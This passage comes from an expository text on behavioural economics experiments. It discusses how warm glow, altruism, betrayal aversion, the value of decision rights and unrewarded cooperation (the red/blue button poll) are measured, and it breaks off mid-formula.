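Token values were whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there were 80 combinations of r and V. Anderson and colleagues count only three where the rules clearly differ: tokens worth 4 or 5 when V is 3, and tokens worth 8 when V is 6. At these points a player's decision involved a few cents at most. The data are slightly more informative than this count suggests, because a player who makes errors also becomes less consistent near a cutoff, so the choices around it help to locate it. Even so, the two rules are straight lines, and points farther from where they cross would separate them better.

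In an earlier version of the study, Palfrey and Prisbrey report that players' average departure from selfish choices, measured as a ratio of r to V, became smaller as V rose. This hints at warm glow, because a fixed 2.2 points is a smaller fraction of V when V is 15 than when it is 3, whereas 1.2 times V is always the same fraction. But the effect was very small, and errors of a constant size in points would also shrink relative to V.

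Anderson and colleagues' evidence for altruism comes largely from varying group size, which Palfrey and Prisbrey kept at four. When each member received 0.3 of every contribution, average contributions rose from 6 to 23 to 58 per cent as groups grew from 4 to 10 to 40 people. Warm glow alone cannot explain this, because a contributor's cost and the act of giving are the same in every group. But when each member received 0.75, group size made no difference and the evidence for altruism disappeared. When Anderson and colleagues estimated warm glow and altruism together, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.98, so they could estimate the sum of the two motives fairly well but could hardly tell how much of it came from each.

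Another difference, which Konow (2007) points out in *Mixed Feelings*, is that Palfrey and Prisbrey's groups played repeatedly, whereas Goeree and colleagues' games were one-shot. The analysis of Palfrey and Prisbrey's data may therefore count strategic contributions as warm glow. Palfrey and Prisbrey included choices where contributing was the selfish option, so they could see errors in both directions and had a firmer basis for estimating w. Goeree and colleagues varied the others' gain much more widely relative to the cost, which is necessary for estimating a.

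Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007), in *Altruism in Experiments*, conclude from the two studies that both motives are probably significant. Two conflicting results alone are weak support for this, but Andreoni had found signs of both motives with a different method. He forced players to contribute a minimum amount and measured how much they cut their voluntary contributions. A pure altruist cares only about what others end up with, so she should cut her voluntary contribution by the full forced amount. Someone who values the act of giving should cut it by less. The average cut was 85 per cent, significantly different from both zero and 100. Konow cautions that even pure altruists may cut their contributions by less than the full amount in such games, because of what they expect from others.

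Konow's own work also gives a reason to be careful with the name "warm glow". He gave people questionnaires about their feelings before and after an unexpected decision about sharing money, and found that giving could go with good or bad feelings depending on the setting. A positive w shows only that some of the price does not depend on b. That part could come from pleasure, a sense of duty, or a wish to do what the experimenter seems to want.

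### Raising the reward for mutual cooperation

Prisoner's dilemma experiments seem to offer much clearer evidence that people respond to the stakes. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people in Santa Barbara each made a single choice. A lone defector earned $7, a lone cooperator $1, and two defectors $2 each. Two cooperators earned between $3 and $6 each, depending on the session.

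| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cost of cooperating if the partner cooperates | Partner's gain from it | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | $2 | 23% |
| $4 | $3 | $3 | 34% |
| $5 | $2 | $4 | 51% |
| $6 | $1 | $5 | 60% |

The two middle columns, calculated from the payoffs, show why we can't attribute the rise in cooperation to the partner's gain. If the partner cooperates, each extra dollar in the mutual payoff lowers the cost of cooperating by a dollar and also raises his gain from it by a dollar. If he defects, cooperating costs $1 and brings him $5 in every session.

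Under the logit rule, the lower cost would raise cooperation even among people who want only money. If they think a partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and μ is $2, they would cooperate 22 per cent of the time when the mutual payoff is $3 and 38 per cent of the time when it is $6. Error alone cannot explain the 60 per cent in the last row, but it could explain a good part of the rise.

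When Charness and colleagues asked the players afterwards what share of people had cooperated, the players' guesses also rose with the mutual payoff. So did the guesses of 199 other people who had only read the instructions. A conditional cooperator would therefore have cooperated more often in the later rows even if she didn't care about her partner's extra gain.

Gächter and colleagues tried to separate these influences with eight games that varied three quantities independently. If T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff, the three are

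- temptation: (T − R)/T
- risk: (P − S)/P
- efficiency: (R − P)/R

When students and online workers played all eight games, cooperation rose with efficiency and fell with temptation, but did not change systematically with risk. Playing a series of games may prompt people to react to whatever changes between them, so Gächter and colleagues also had online workers each play only one of the eight. There, only efficiency had a significant effect, so lower temptation to defect is not the only reason people cooperate more in efficient games.

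Efficiency differs from b, however. Suppose Ann's and Ben's payments in the £2 game each gave the other player £3 instead of £6. Going back to £6 raises efficiency from 20 to 50 per cent, but it also raises what Ann herself earns from mutual cooperation from £5 to £8. Charness and colleagues mention a theory of magical thinking, in which players choose partly as if their own choice influenced the other's. If Ann thought this way, she would respond to efficiency because she wanted the extra £3 for herself, even if she didn't care about Ben. Temptation falls from 29 to 20 per cent although defecting gains Ann £2 in both versions, so holding these percentages constant also differs from holding the cost in pounds constant.

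Schneider and Shields came closer to varying b alone. They took the version in which both players earn $4 from mutual cooperation and raised one player's payoff to $6, leaving the other player's payoffs unchanged. If her partner cooperated, cooperating still cost her $3, but it now gained him $5 instead of $3. She also had more reason to expect him to cooperate, because defecting would gain him only $1 instead of $3.

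Nevertheless, players in her position cooperated significantly less. Schneider and Shields attribute this to inequality aversion, since mutual cooperation would now leave the player $2 behind her partner. Her price can therefore fall as b rises if the extra gain puts the partner ahead. The players whose own share rose to $6 hardly changed their behaviour. About 35 per cent cooperated in the equal game and 36 per cent in the unequal one, although cooperating had become $2 cheaper for them if the partner cooperated. In a sequential version, players on the lower payoff who knew that their partner had cooperated were only slightly, and not significantly, less cooperative in the unequal game. So doubts about whether the partner would cooperate may explain part of the fall in cooperation.

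Inequality doesn't always have this effect. Goeree and colleagues tested for it in their data and found the reverse: people preferred others to earn more even when those others were already ahead. They suggest that inequality matters more when people are focused on dividing a sum. In Ann's lists, the experimenter could reduce Ben's starting money by £3 whenever Ben's gain rises by £3. Ben would then end with the same amount as before if Ann pays, but he would be poorer if she keeps her money. His being poorer might itself make her more generous.

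### When a selfish player responds to b

Holding the cost fixed and varying the benefit is not enough if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose Ann and Ben play many rounds, with a probability δ of another round each time. In every round, each can pay c to give the other b, and Ben follows the grim trigger rule, like the robot in the previous section. If Ann wants only money, she compares two options. Always paying earns her b − c in each round, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total on average. Keeping her money from the start earns her b once. Paying is at least as good when

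c ≤ δb

Her switching price is therefore δb. If δ is 1/2, she accepts costs up to £1.50 when b is £3, and up to £3 when b is £6. An altruist with an a of 1/2 and no warm glow would have the same switching prices in a single round.

The same reasoning applies to the payoffs Charness and colleagues used. If people played that game repeatedly, grim trigger could sustain cooperation when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 7 − 5δ dollars, or $4.50 when δ is 1/2. Charness and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits from repeated dealings in ordinary life into a single round with a stranger. If so, people might respond to b even in a one-shot game out of a habit that usually benefits them.

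An experimenter can separate the two by raising what Ben receives from Ann while keeping what she receives from him at £6. If Ann is selfish and doesn't expect Ben's larger gain to change how he plays, her switching price in the repeated game is 6δ however much he gains. An altruist's price still rises with Ben's gain.

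## What do people pay to enter, avoid or change a strategic situation?

Some experiments measure how much people value a whole game rather than a single move in it, so the results depend heavily on what players expect others to do. Experimenters have sold places in a game, let players swap one game for another, and asked people how good the odds must be before they will rely on a stranger.

### Selling places in a safer dilemma

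In *Compensating the cooperators*, Bohnet and Kübler (2005) sold students in Boston the right to play a prisoner's dilemma that partly insured cooperators. In the ordinary game, two cooperators earned 350 cents each, two defectors earned 150 each, a lone defector earned 500 and a lone cooperator earned nothing. In the insured game, a lone cooperator earned 100 cents and the other payoffs were the same. Defecting is dominant in both games.

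Everyone began with the ordinary game and bid for a limited number of places in the insured one. The highest bidders won, and each paid the highest losing bid. Winners and losers then played in separate groups, with a new partner in each of five rounds.

The insurance is useless to a defector, who is never a lone cooperator. If people cooperate equally often in both games, a defector who wants only money should bid nothing. A player who intends to cooperate gains 100 cents whenever her partner defects, which is worth about 67 cents a round if a third of players cooperate. But if cooperators buy most of the places, defectors will want to join them. Let p be the share of cooperators in the ordinary game and q their share in the insured one. In cents, a place in the insured game is then worth

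350(q − p) to a defector

350(q − p) + 100(1 − q) to a cooperator

A cooperator should therefore outbid a defector, but only by what the insurance pays her on average. This gap shrinks as the auction gets better at selecting cooperators. If everyone in the insured game cooperated, the insurance would never pay out, and a place would be worth as much money to a defector as to a cooperator. Only a cooperator who also enjoyed mutual cooperation for its own sake would then have a reason to bid more.

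In the first round after the auction, about half of the winners cooperated, compared with about a fifth of the losers. When Bohnet and Kübler assigned 48 other students to the games without an auction, 29 per cent of those in the insured game cooperated and 42 per cent of those in the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurance alone did not make people cooperate. Winners may have cooperated partly because they expected other winners to, but later bids suggest that cooperators were also trying to find each other. Among players in the ordinary game, those who had just cooperated with a defector bid the most for a place in the insured game.

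The sorting was far from complete. About a third of the first-round cooperators failed to win a place, and defectors took about half of the places, even in sessions where only a third of the players could win one. Cooperation then collapsed about as quickly as it did without an auction. Of the first-round cooperators who met another cooperator, 75 per cent cooperated again at least once, compared with 24 per cent of those who met a defector.

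The prices also differed widely from what the places were worth. In one session with few places, half of the players in the insured game and a fifth of those in the ordinary game cooperated in the first round. By the formulas above, a place was worth 105 cents to a defector and 155 to a cooperator, but it sold for 225. In a session with many places, a place worth 140 cents to a defector sold for 85. Prices moved closer to the true values over the five rounds. Bohnet and Kübler point out that a player who wants to bid rationally has to guess how often people will cooperate in both games after the auction has sorted them. As in the £2 game, a hopeful defector may therefore value a place more than a committed cooperator does.

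Orbell and Dawes (1993) let people avoid the game instead. As Bohnet and Kübler describe it, players could either leave with nothing or play a prisoner's dilemma in which they made a profit only if their partner cooperated. The cooperation rate was higher than in a dilemma that nobody could leave. Orbell and Dawes suggest that selfish players left because they underestimated how many others would cooperate. If so, they left a game they could have exploited. People do seem to judge others by themselves. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018) found that trustworthy people trust more because they believe others are like them. Orbell and Dawes's experiment cannot show how the people who left would have played, whereas Bohnet and Kübler could observe the losers of their auction.

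### Why people choose to keep a dilemma

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, let people choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which cooperating is best for oneself. The second game resembles the dilemma with a small tax on cooperating and a larger one on defecting. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, used the same tax game and added two alternatives, in which a lone defector pays a prize to a lone cooperator. These are a player's earnings in Ghidoni and colleagues' experiment:

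| Outcome for the player | Dilemma | Tax game | Tax and prize | Prize only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Only she cooperates | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Only she defects | 11 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

About 53 per cent of Dal Bó and colleagues' participants, students at Brown and Berkeley, preferred the dilemma to the tax game, as did 72.5 per cent of Ghidoni and colleagues' participants in Valencia. Two players who want only money will both defect in the dilemma and earn 5 each, while in the tax game they will both cooperate and earn 8 each. Anyone who foresees this should choose the tax game.

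Dal Bó and colleagues' explanation is that people notice the tax but underestimate how much it will change what others do. Suppose a player who wants only money thinks her partner will cooperate with probability r in the dilemma and t in the tax game. She expects 5 + 6r from defecting in the dilemma and 2 + 6t from cooperating in the tax game, so she prefers the tax game only if

t ≥ r + 1/2

She has to believe that the tax makes her partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The tax did have an effect that large. When Ghidoni and colleagues assigned games to groups by coin toss, cooperation in the tax game rose by 53–75 points relative to groups that stayed in the dilemma. But people had to choose before playing the tax game. A player who guessed that 30 per cent of people cooperate in the dilemma and 70 per cent in the tax game would expect 6.8 from the dilemma and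 6.2 from the tax game, so she would keep the dilemma.

Suppose that cooperating is worth an extra 3 points to her in either game. She will cooperate in both, so the 3 points cancel out, and she prefers the tax game if t is at least r + 1/6. Valuing cooperation makes the tax game more attractive, because she would have given up points to cooperate anyway. But if she thinks that people behave the same way in both games, she will keep the dilemma however much she values cooperating. She might also keep it because she values making a sacrifice, which the tax game gives her no chance to do, and the experimenter could not tell these two reasons apart from her choice.

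In a study by Ghidoni and colleagues, participants played five rounds of the dilemma, then each chose a game for the next five. The software picked one person's choice to apply to a whole group. Before learning which game they would play, participants estimated how likely people in earlier sessions had been to cooperate in each game. Of the 120 people offered the tax game, 78 per cent overestimated cooperation in the dilemma and 52.5 per cent underestimated it in the tax game. Those who expected 10 points more cooperation in the tax game were about 9 points less likely to choose the dilemma.

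The two games with a prize are designed to appeal to pessimists. Someone who expects to be the only cooperator would earn 2 in the tax game, 7 in the game with both tax and prize, and 11 with the prize alone, compared with 5 from mutual defection in the dilemma. When the alternative was the tax game, 72.5 per cent of people chose the dilemma. That share fell to 58.3 per cent when the alternative had both tax and prize, and to 30 per cent when it had only the prize. Pessimism about the new game no longer predicted people's choices when they were offered the prize alone. Cooperating is dominant in all three alternatives, so how much people value cooperation can't easily explain these differences.

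The same arithmetic suggests why many people still rejected the tax and prize. A player who wants only money should keep the dilemma if she thinks the share of people who cooperate in it is above a threshold, which lies between a third and a half depending on what she expects in the new game. For the prize alone, the threshold is at least two-thirds. Of the people who turned down the prize-only game, 69 per cent overestimated cooperation in the dilemma, but their estimates may still have been below two-thirds. Some of them had probably made a mistake or expected to go on defecting themselves.

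To test whether people fail to foresee their own behaviour, Ghidoni and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual defection in the tax-and-prize game from 1 to 5. People who expected to keep defecting would then be no worse off in the new game if their partner defected too. Support for the dilemma fell only from 58.3 to 50.8 per cent, a statistically insignificant drop, though it fell by about 18 points among those who understood the instructions well. Ghidoni and colleagues conclude, like Dal Bó and colleagues, that the main problem is failing to foresee what others will do. But the evidence from beliefs is only correlational, and the prize-only game has a larger prize than the tax-and-prize game as well as no taxes.

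An experimenter who measures what people would pay to swap the dilemma for the dilemma-free tax game could easily mistake a difference in forecasts for a difference in how much they value cooperation. Suppose two people want only money. One expects everyone to defect in the dilemma and cooperate in the tax game, so she would give up as much as 3 points to swap. The other expects 30 per cent cooperation in the dilemma and 70 per cent in the tax game, and would have to receive 0.6 points to swap. He values cooperation no less than she does, and his price is lower because of his forecast. Telling both of them how often earlier players cooperated in each game would remove much of the difference.

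### The lowest odds people accept from a stranger

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then reward or exploit her. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, compared such a game with two gambles decided by chance. In all three versions, the decision maker could take a sure $10 or take a chance on $15 or $8.

In the trust game, the other player chose either to give the decision maker $15 and earn $15 herself, or to leave him with $8 and earn $22. The risky dictator game had the same two pairs of payoffs, but a random draw chose between the pairs and the second person was a passive recipient. The solo gamble had the same draw but no second person.

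Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decision maker for the lowest chance of getting $15 rather than $8 at which he would give up the sure $10, instead of asking for a price. In the trust game, this meant the lowest acceptable share of trustworthy people among the possible partners. They then compared his answer with the actual chance, which was 29 per cent in the two gambles and almost the same in the trust game. He received $10 if his answer was higher than the actual chance, and otherwise took the gamble. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, his answer decided whether he took the gamble but did not affect its odds. Someone who judges gambles by their average payoff and cares only about his own money should answer (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or 28.6 per cent, in every version.

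| Version | People deciding | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo gamble | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| Risky dictator game | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| Trust game | 31 | 54% | 50% |

Adding a passive recipient lowered the average answer by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Letting that person decide raised it by a statistically significant 22 points. The average was therefore 17 points higher in the trust game than in the solo gamble, but that difference combines the effect of relying on another person with the effect of caring what that person earns. The risky dictator game separates the two effects because both people's possible earnings are the same as in the trust game.

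The gap can also be expressed in money. Each percentage point of chance is worth 7 cents on average, so people wanted about $1.54 more in expected earnings before they would rely on a stranger instead of a draw. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to betrayal aversion, an extra displeasure at losing money because another person chose to exploit one's trust. If k is the cost of that displeasure in dollars, someone who judges gambles by their average and answers 54 per cent must satisfy

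10 = 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × (8 − k)

which makes k about $3.90. For that person, betrayal hurts about twice as much as losing the $2 does.

### Is it betrayal or uncertainty about people?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their data fit other explanations. People may dislike giving up control to someone else, judging a stranger's character, or putting another person in an awkward position. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour aversion to betrayal as the explanation because, in experiments on wages and effort, employers pay to punish workers who respond to a generous wage by shirking. Those employers evidently resent betrayal once it has happened, but this does not show that expecting to feel that resentment explains the 22-point gap in the odds people demand beforehand.

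Other experiments have found the same gap. In *Betrayal aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues compared a trust game with a risky decision in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People generally demanded better odds when another person decided the outcome than when chance did. *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) also reports betrayal aversion in its first experiment, and it did not differ between partners from a person's own group and those from other groups.

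Confusion about Bohnet and Zeckhauser's unusual procedure is unlikely to explain the average gap between the social and non-social risks, although it can make individual answers unreliable. Quercia (2016), in *Eliciting and Measuring Betrayal Aversion using the BDM Mechanism*, compared the procedure with a version designed to be easier to understand. The clearer version substantially reduced mistakes and changed the spread of answers, but the average gap stayed about the same.

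A more serious objection is that people may dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. Bohnet and Zeckhauser argued that people's guesses about the actual chance should not affect their answers, because each person only states the odds he would accept. But he has to answer without knowing the actual chance. Suppose he is so cautious that he judges each possible answer by the worst odds he could face. Whether he answers 29, 54 or 90 per cent, he either receives $10 or takes a gamble worth more than $10 on average. The worst case is about equally good for all of these answers, so he has no reason to state the lowest. Dislike of ambiguity can therefore raise his answer even if he does not fear betrayal.

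The chance was also hidden in the two gambles, so ambiguity can explain the gap only if people treat uncertainty about other people differently from uncertainty about a number in an envelope. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that people do. They call uncertainty about other people social ambiguity, and it can arise even when the people involved are not playing a game with each other. They showed in theory that attitudes to ambiguity can affect answers in the trust game, then ran an experiment that controlled for social ambiguity. They found that social ambiguity, rather than betrayal aversion, could explain their results. They also found that the complexity of a strategic situation makes people perceive more ambiguity and respond less to differences in likelihood.

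*What you don't know won't hurt you* also addresses the concern that something other than betrayal, such as loss aversion, could cause the gap. It used a new design that varied how the uncertainty was resolved to isolate betrayal aversion, and the results supported that explanation. The two designs led to different conclusions about the cause, so it is safer to treat the 22 points as the effect of relying on a person in that experiment than as a measure of how much betrayal hurts.

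Cubitt, Gächter and Quercia (2017), in *Conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion*, tested whether conditional cooperators are more averse to betrayal than other people. They found strong evidence of this link when they measured betrayal aversion with imagined scenarios, but not when they used the standard procedure with money. They argue that the scenarios avoid problems with the standard measure. But no money depended on the scenario answers, and someone who likes to present herself as fair-minded may give similar answers about both cooperation and betrayal.

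Whatever its cause, reluctance to rely on people could distort the measured value of cooperating in the £2 game. Suppose Ann values cooperating at £3.40, but being the only one to pay would upset her as much as losing £1. If Ben is equally likely to pay or keep, she will give up at most £2.90 to cooperate, so her switching price on the list falls from £3 to £2. In the solo version, she still stops at £0. The value of cooperating therefore appears £1 lower, although she wants to help Ben as much as before.

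To address this, the experimenter could borrow from the risky dictator game and add a list in which Ben still receives £6 when Ann pays, but a random draw decides whether he pays her. The chance of payment in the draw should equal Ann's estimate of the chance that Ben would choose to pay. If she switches at £3 on this list and at £2 when Ben decides for himself, the £1 difference reflects her reluctance to rely on him. The £3 difference between this list and the solo price of £0 then comes closer to what cooperating is worth to her.

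### Paying to keep control

People may also want to make a decision themselves even when they do not expect a better outcome. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate this wish from concerns about money and risk. Participants played in pairs, a principal and an agent. The principal could keep the right to decide or hand it to the agent. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost that person more but made the project more likely to succeed.

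She first stated what she would do if she kept the right, and the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give it up. If she answered truthfully, she was indifferent between keeping control and handing it over to an agent who exerted exactly that effort. The effort levels determined the chances of success, so each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs.

The experimenters later asked the participant how much sure money each lottery was worth to her, with no decision right attached to either. She had been indifferent between keeping control and handing it over, so if she cared only about the outcomes, she should value the two resulting lotteries equally. Suppose instead that she valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the one from handing it over at 115. She had then required a lottery worth 15 points more to give up control, so the right to decide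 was worth 15 points to her. The large majority of participants placed a positive value on that right.

This matching solves two problems that recur in the other experiments. People's attitudes to risk affect both stages, so risk aversion alone does not produce a difference between them. The principal also names the effort that would satisfy her, and the second lottery uses that figure, so she does not have to guess what the agent will do. The people who chose between the dilemma and the tax game had to forecast their partners' behaviour in both.

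The same approach could show whether Ann values Ben's gain itself or being the one who gives it to him. In the list where she starts with £6, she is indifferent between paying and keeping her money when the cost is £3.40. If she pays, she ends with £8.60 or £2.60, depending on what Ben does, and he receives £6. If she keeps her money, she ends with £12 or £6 and he receives nothing from her. The experimenter could replace these two options with lotteries that have the same earnings for both people and give Ann a stated 50 per cent chance of the higher sum. A computer would assign the outcomes, so Ann would not be giving Ben anything.

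Suppose she values the lottery in which Ben receives £6 at £7.60, and the other lottery at £9. Her own earnings average £5.60 in the first lottery, so Ben's £6 is worth £2 to her even when it comes from a computer. The remaining £1.40 of her £3.40 depends on her making the choice in a game with Ben. It could include warm glow or a wish to look generous, and reluctance to rely on Ben would reduce it. To exclude that reluctance, the experimenter would also have to replace Ben's decision in the original list with a random draw.

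The method depends on the first answer being accurate. A principal who overstates the effort she requires, perhaps because she treats the question as a negotiation, will appear to value control more than she does. If Ann states £3.40 when she would give up only £2.40, the lottery built from her answer will be £1 too low, and the experimenter will attribute £1 too much to her wish to cooperate in person.

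## Why do people cooperate when cooperation cannot earn them more?

In the £2 game, Ann and Ben both end up richer if they both pay than if neither does. People also cooperate without this reward. In 2023 a Twitter user asked others to choose between a blue pill and a red one. If more than half chose blue, everyone would live. Otherwise, only those who chose red would live. Red is always safe, but 65 per cent of the more than 68,000 voters chose blue.

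Nobody's life or money depended on that poll. Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, turned it into a game for seven players with real payments. Each player chooses between a safe option, which always pays R, and a group option, which pays R if at least four of the seven choose it and a smaller sum, C, if fewer do. Choosing the group option counts as cooperating. If Ann is one of the seven, she earns:

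| Ann's choice | At least three of the other six cooperate | Fewer than three do |
|---|---|---|
| **Group option** | R | C |
| **Safe option** | R | R |

Seven defectors earn as much as seven cooperators, so this is not a social dilemma as defined earlier. Ann's cooperation can help only other people who have cooperated. If exactly three of the other six have cooperated, her choice determines whether those three get R or C.

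Ann can always secure R by playing safe, which removes several selfish reasons to cooperate. A selfish player gains nothing from the others' cooperation, so she has no reason to encourage it. Even if she expects everyone else to cooperate, she can't earn more by cooperating, because playing safe pays just as much.

Selfish players could still end up cooperating. If all seven cooperate, none can earn more by switching alone, so universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Universal defection is also a Nash equilibrium. But if there is any chance that enough players will press the wrong key, cooperating earns slightly less on average than defecting. Konovalov and colleagues therefore consider universal defection the most plausible outcome.

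### What the players did

Ninety-eight people, recruited online in the summer of 2024, played ten rounds in 14 fixed groups of seven. The two options appeared as a circle and a triangle. After each round, players saw their own earnings and how many people had chosen each shape, but not who had chosen which. They kept their earnings from all ten rounds and received £12.44 on average, including a £2 fee, for about ten minutes' work.

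Each group played one of three versions:

| R | C | Players | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, round one | Rounds in which the group reached four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0 | 42 | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| £1 | 50p | 42 | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| £2 | £0 | 14 | 44% | 71% | 55% |

Across the three versions, 36 per cent of players cooperated in every round and 18 per cent never did.

### What does cooperating cost?

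Suppose Ann plays the first version and thinks that each of the other six has a 70 per cent chance of cooperating, independently of the rest. Konovalov and colleagues take this figure from observed choices. The probability that exactly k of the six cooperate is then

P(k) = [6! / (k!(6 − k)!)] × 0.7^k × 0.3^(6 − k)

Cooperating loses Ann £1 if k is 0, 1 or 2, which happens with probability 7.0 per cent, so it costs her 7p on average. If k is exactly 3, which happens with probability 18.5 per cent, she earns £1 either way, but cooperating also brings £1 to each of three other people. This raises their combined earnings by 56p on average. In the remaining 74 per cent of cases, her choice makes no difference to anyone.

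Ann should therefore cooperate if a pound for someone else is worth at least 13p to her (7.0 ÷ 55.6). Goeree and colleagues estimated that a typical student valued a dollar for someone else at 10 cents. Someone with that level of concern would play safe here, but would cooperate if she thought each of the others was at least 74 per cent likely to do so. A modest concern for others is therefore enough to justify cooperating, though how much Ann needs depends heavily on how likely she thinks the others are to cooperate.

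| Chance that each of the others cooperates | Cooperating fails | Ann is decisive | Average cost to Ann | Average gain to the others | Weight on others needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 74p | 56p | 1.34 |
| 50% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 34p | 94p | 0.37 |
| 70% | 7.0% | 18.5% | 7p | 56p | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.1p | 4p | 0.03 |

In the top row, Ann would have to value a stranger's pound more than her own. An altruist who expects the others to play safe will also play safe, because few people will need rescuing and she probably can't rescue them.

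This is also the main argument for red in the poll. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, points out that everyone lives if everyone presses red. He adds that with 8 billion voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is so small that choosing blue would be crazy. But the number of lives that depend on a decisive vote grows as its probability shrinks. Suppose a voter thinks the share choosing blue is equally likely to be any figure from 40 to 80 per cent. Her chance of being decisive is about one in 3.2 billion, and a decisive vote would save 4 billion people, so choosing blue saves 1.25 lives on average. It also gives her a 25 per cent risk of dying. Blue is the better choice if she values another person's life at least a fifth as much as her own. But if she were sure that blue would get less than 45 per cent, Soave would be right, because she would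 die without saving anyone.

### Can error or indifference explain the choices?

Random error alone cannot explain these rates. Under the logit rule from the first section, a player who cares only about money chooses the group option at most half the time, because it never earns more than the safe one. In the first round, before anyone had seen what the others did, 67 of the 98 players cooperated. If each player had chosen by coin toss, 67 or more would cooperate in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

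Konovalov and colleagues make a similar argument about limited reasoning. In level-k models, players at the lowest level choose at random, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to the level below. The safe option is the best reply to random play, and players at all higher levels choose it too. If 40 per cent of people were at the lowest level, only half of them, choosing at random, would cooperate, or 20 per cent of everyone.

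A preference for one of the shapes cannot explain the rates either. The circle was the group option in some groups and the triangle in others, and the shapes switched places on the screen between rounds. Players showed no preference for either shape or side.

Colour seems to matter little in the poll too. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked half of its sample of 1,112 US adults to choose between a red and a blue button; 64 per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and the rest were unsure. For the other half, yellow replaced blue and purple replaced red, and 62 per cent chose yellow and 24 per cent purple. Differences this small could be due to chance.

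None of these checks rules out indifference, because an indifferent player may not choose at random. If he expects the group to succeed, he expects £1 from either option and may pick the one that sounds friendlier. A group of such players could cooperate in every round. The 50 per cent limit applies only to errors equally likely in both directions.

Swapping the shapes also doesn't disrupt a habit of choosing the group option when it costs almost nothing, because the player reads in the instructions which shape depends on the others and chooses that one. In the first version, groups reached four in 90 per cent of rounds, so the habit rarely cost anyone money. If Ann expected 90 per cent cooperation, she would have given up about a tenth of a penny per round.

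Konovalov and colleagues found that players' choices in one round strongly predicted their choices in the next, whereas what they had just earned had no significant effect. We would expect this from people with settled preferences, but also from people who were not reconsidering at all. Some players kept cooperating after their group had fallen short, which is harder to explain as a habit that costs them little. However, a default player, who ignores the cost, would also do this, as would an altruist who thought the group needed only one more cooperator.

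Confusion could also explain some of the cooperation. Konovalov and colleagues argue that a lack of sophistication could only reduce cooperation in this game. That is true of the players in level-k models, but not of a player who wrongly assumes that the group option pays more when it succeeds, as it does in most games of this kind. As long as his group keeps reaching four, he earns £1 every round and never finds out that the safe option would have paid the same.

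### Does it matter that the polls were hypothetical?

The poll question became popular again in April 2026, when the blogger Tim Urban posted it with buttons instead of pills. According to The Tab's *The Red Button vs Blue Button dilemma is causing chaos on TikTok* (2026), 57.9 per cent of almost 100,000 voters chose blue. Blue also won a poll by the YouTuber MrBeast four days later.

These voters could look generous without giving anything up. One TikTok user quoted by The Tab, for example, claimed not to care about dying and to want as many people as possible to live. The wording may also favour blue, since the question mentions everyone surviving only in connection with the blue button. Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026) offers a version with the same consequences in which red sounds like the obvious choice: nothing happens to anyone who presses red, and anyone who presses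 blue dies unless more than half press blue. YouGov's two questions differed only in their colours, so it would be worth asking half of a sample this version.

In Konovalov and colleagues' experiment, players chose between shapes with money at stake, and 68 per cent cooperated in the first round, close to the 65 per cent in the 2023 poll. So most people can cooperate even when the stakes are real and the choice isn't framed as life or death. But the two results don't show that people would risk their lives as readily as £1.

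Pirate Wires also reports an informal test by Aella, who runs a small social media site called Glosso. A random 10 per cent of its users had to choose a colour, and those who picked blue would be permanently banned if fewer than half of the group did. The outcome was reportedly the same as in the polls, but without figures this is weak evidence. Konovalov and colleagues have so far released their experiment only as a working paper, and no later one appears to have repeated the game for money.

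### Do higher stakes reduce cooperation?

Konovalov and colleagues were surprised that cooperation was lower in both of the other versions. Doubling R to £2 doubles both Ann's average cost, to 14p, and the others' average gain, to £1.11. Raising C to 50p instead halves both, to 3.5p and 28p. The ratio of cost to gain stays the same, so the weight she needs is 0.13 in all three versions.

Konovalov and colleagues use a standard model of social preferences by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which a player's satisfaction is

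(1 − λ) × own earnings + λ × [δ × lowest earnings + (1 − δ) × total earnings]

Here λ measures how much Ann cares about the group, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to whoever earns least. If each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of cooperating, Ann needs a λ of at least 0.13 to cooperate when δ is 0, and at least 0.28 when δ is 1. These thresholds don't depend on R − C, because every difference her choice can make, to her or to anyone else, is a multiple of it. R − C also cancels out in the usual model of inequality aversion, because the gaps between players' earnings grow in proportion to it.

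To allow for the payoff effects, Konovalov and colleagues change the second part of the formula:

(1 − λ) × own earnings + λ × (sum of each other player's earnings^ρ)^(1/κ)

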